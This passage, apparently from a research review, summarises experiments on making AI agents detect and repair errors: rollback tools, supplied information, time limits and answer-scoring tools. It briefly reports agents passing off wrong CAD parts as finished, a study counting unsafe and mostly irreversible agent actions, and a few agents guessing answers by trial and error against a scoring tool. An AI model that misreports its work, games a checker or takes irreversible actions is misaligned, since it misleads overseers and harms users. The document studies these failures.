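The checker held back only three wrong parts, which can't account for most of the drop in silent failures. Crashes probably explain some of it, because an attempt that crashes doesn't deliver a wrong part, and the coder crashed more often when it received the checker's feedback instead of the CAD program's own error messages. A customer may well prefer a visible crash to a part that doesn't fit, but somebody still has to design the part after a crash.

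### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that detects its own failure may still be unable to repair the damage. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that saves the agent's files and conversation before each decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The tool restores the files and conversation to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

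They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of five to 12 requirements. After every rejected submission, a program told the agent which requirement it had failed first. A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers also ran three of the strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Strategy after a rejection | Engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 | Engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
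|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Start over with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewind to a chosen point | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

For GPT-5.4, starting over accounted for 15.8 of the 25.6 points that rewinding gained on the engineering tasks. On Terminal-Bench, starting over did worse than carrying on, perhaps because it also throws away good work.

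In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of them deliberately faulty. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote the faulty files. The agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. The agent that started over got them back each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed 26 attempts. The agent that could rewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

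In the cleanest comparison, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed, made two copies of each, and let both continue from the same state, one with the rewind tool and one without. The copies with the tool completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for those without it. Because both copies had the same task and the same earlier errors, this is good evidence that the tool helps agents repair their errors.

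Agents succeeded less often on the engineering tasks when any one of the tool's three parts was removed. Their success rate fell from 87.8% to 43.9% when the harness didn't restore the files, and to 51.2% without the note. Both rates were lower than with no rewinding. The rate fell to 65.9% when the harness left the failed attempt in the conversation, which fits the evidence that models repeat mistakes that stay in their context.

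The program in these experiments reported failures to the agent, so they tested repair much more than detection. The researchers also set no limit on steps or computing. Rewinding only restores files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer. This matters because Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, and 75% of those were irreversible.

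### Changing the information, the model and the time limit

Wiedmann and colleagues tested all 432 combinations of five settings, running each combination five times per task. Their agents worked on scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, that required finding and running a specialised model published by other scientists.

They measured the effect of a setting as the difference between its best and worst average score, divided by the typical spread between runs of the same configuration. These are the ranges over the three tasks where the specialised model was better than the agent's own model:

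| Setting | What varied | Effect, three Qwen3.5 models | Effect, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | From the task alone to a full recipe | 1.5–1.9 | 0.5–1.7 |
| Model | From 35 to 397 billion parameters | 0.2–1.3 | – |
| Reasoning | None, discarded or kept | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Time | 5, 10 or 20 minutes | 0.1–0.3 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Instruction to verify | From none to "don't submit unless convinced" | 0.1 | 0.1–0.3 |

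For the Qwen models, better information had the largest effect on every task. It also made runs cheaper and the agents less overconfident. This partly supports the generation explanation, since the agents made fewer errors when they knew more, but an agent can also get information by asking for it.

The ranking depends partly on the levels the researchers chose. A full recipe is a much bigger change than an extra hint because it does some of the agent's work. For Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered more than information.

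More time usually let more runs finish, but the Qwen agents' scores didn't always improve. On the galaxy task, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, these were the mean scores of the runs that finished:

| Information | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| Name of the right specialised model | −0.51 | −0.52 |
| Also how to load and run it | −0.61 | −0.38 |
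| Also a full recipe | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Agents given only the task description did worse when they had more time, perhaps because they pursued a bad approach further. Extra time helped once they knew how to run the specialised model. Across the three tasks, more time also raised the largest Qwen model's average score and lowered the smallest model's. The smallest model's average fell partly because weak runs that would have timed out now finished and were counted.

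### Telling agents how accurate their answers are

Instructing agents to verify their work raised the share of runs in which they compared their answer with some reference only slightly, from 19% to 22%. In about three quarters of runs, they checked only the format. So Wiedmann and colleagues gave two models a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution whenever the agent called it.

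The share of runs with a real comparison roughly tripled, and scores improved on all four tasks. On a scale where 0 is the agent's own model working alone and 1 is the specialised model, the average over the three tasks rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-122B and from 0.87 to 0.89 for Step-3.7-Flash. The agents' overconfidence also fell sharply. Few agents used the tool to find the right answer by trial and error, and excluding those runs hardly changed the results.

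The scoring tool helped little on the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions. With it, accuracy rose only from 71% to 73% for one model and from 68% to 72% for the other. The agents' own model could answer 97% of the questions correctly without help, while the specialised model answered only 67% correctly, yet almost every agent used the specialised model. The agents could see that nearly three answers in ten were wrong, but they didn't switch to the much better method. They were able to answer the questions, so their failure to switch is a fairly clear case of poor judgment.

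Few real tasks come with a tool that has access to the correct answer. An employer could provide a weaker version, such as a set of past cases with known results, but nobody has measured how much of the benefit would remain.

### Which fixes raise completion

Voting, choosing among runs, rewinding and better information increased the number of correct results without a person taking over any work. The outside checker in Leni did too, but only slightly. Handing work to a person and using the CAD pipeline both reduced wrong results, but neither raised the number of tasks the system completed. Extra time can add wrong results if an agent that would have run out of time submits a bad answer instead.

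| Intervention | Factor changed | Gain | Task type | Remaining confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and voting | Errors per step (*e*) | About 1,000 expected errors reduced to none | Puzzle with a known strategy | Several calls per step; strategy supplied |
| Scout chooses a run | Selection among finished runs | 84.3% → 90.2%, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Command-line work | Training on similar tasks |
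| Outside checker in Leni | Detection of errors (part of *u*) | 89.75% → 91.25% | Spreadsheets | Vendor's own test; agent already checked itself |
| Planner, coder and checker | Reporting wrong work as finished | Silent failures 22 → 4 of 156; no more correct parts | CAD | More crashes |
| Rewinding | Repair (part of *u*) | 62.2% → 87.8%; 78.0% by starting over | Engineering | A program reports each failure; no limit on computing |
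| Full recipe | Errors (*e*) | Largest effect for Qwen models | Scientific computing | Recipe does part of the work |
| More time | Chance to finish and improve | More runs finish; scores rise or fall | Scientific computing | Different runs count towards the average |
| Instruction to verify | Decision to check (part of *u*) | Almost none | Scientific computing | Agents mostly checked only the format |
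| Accuracy tool | Detection of errors (part of *u*) | 0.82 → 0.92 and 0.87 → 0.89 of the gap closed | Scientific computing | Tool knows the correct answer; runs take longer |
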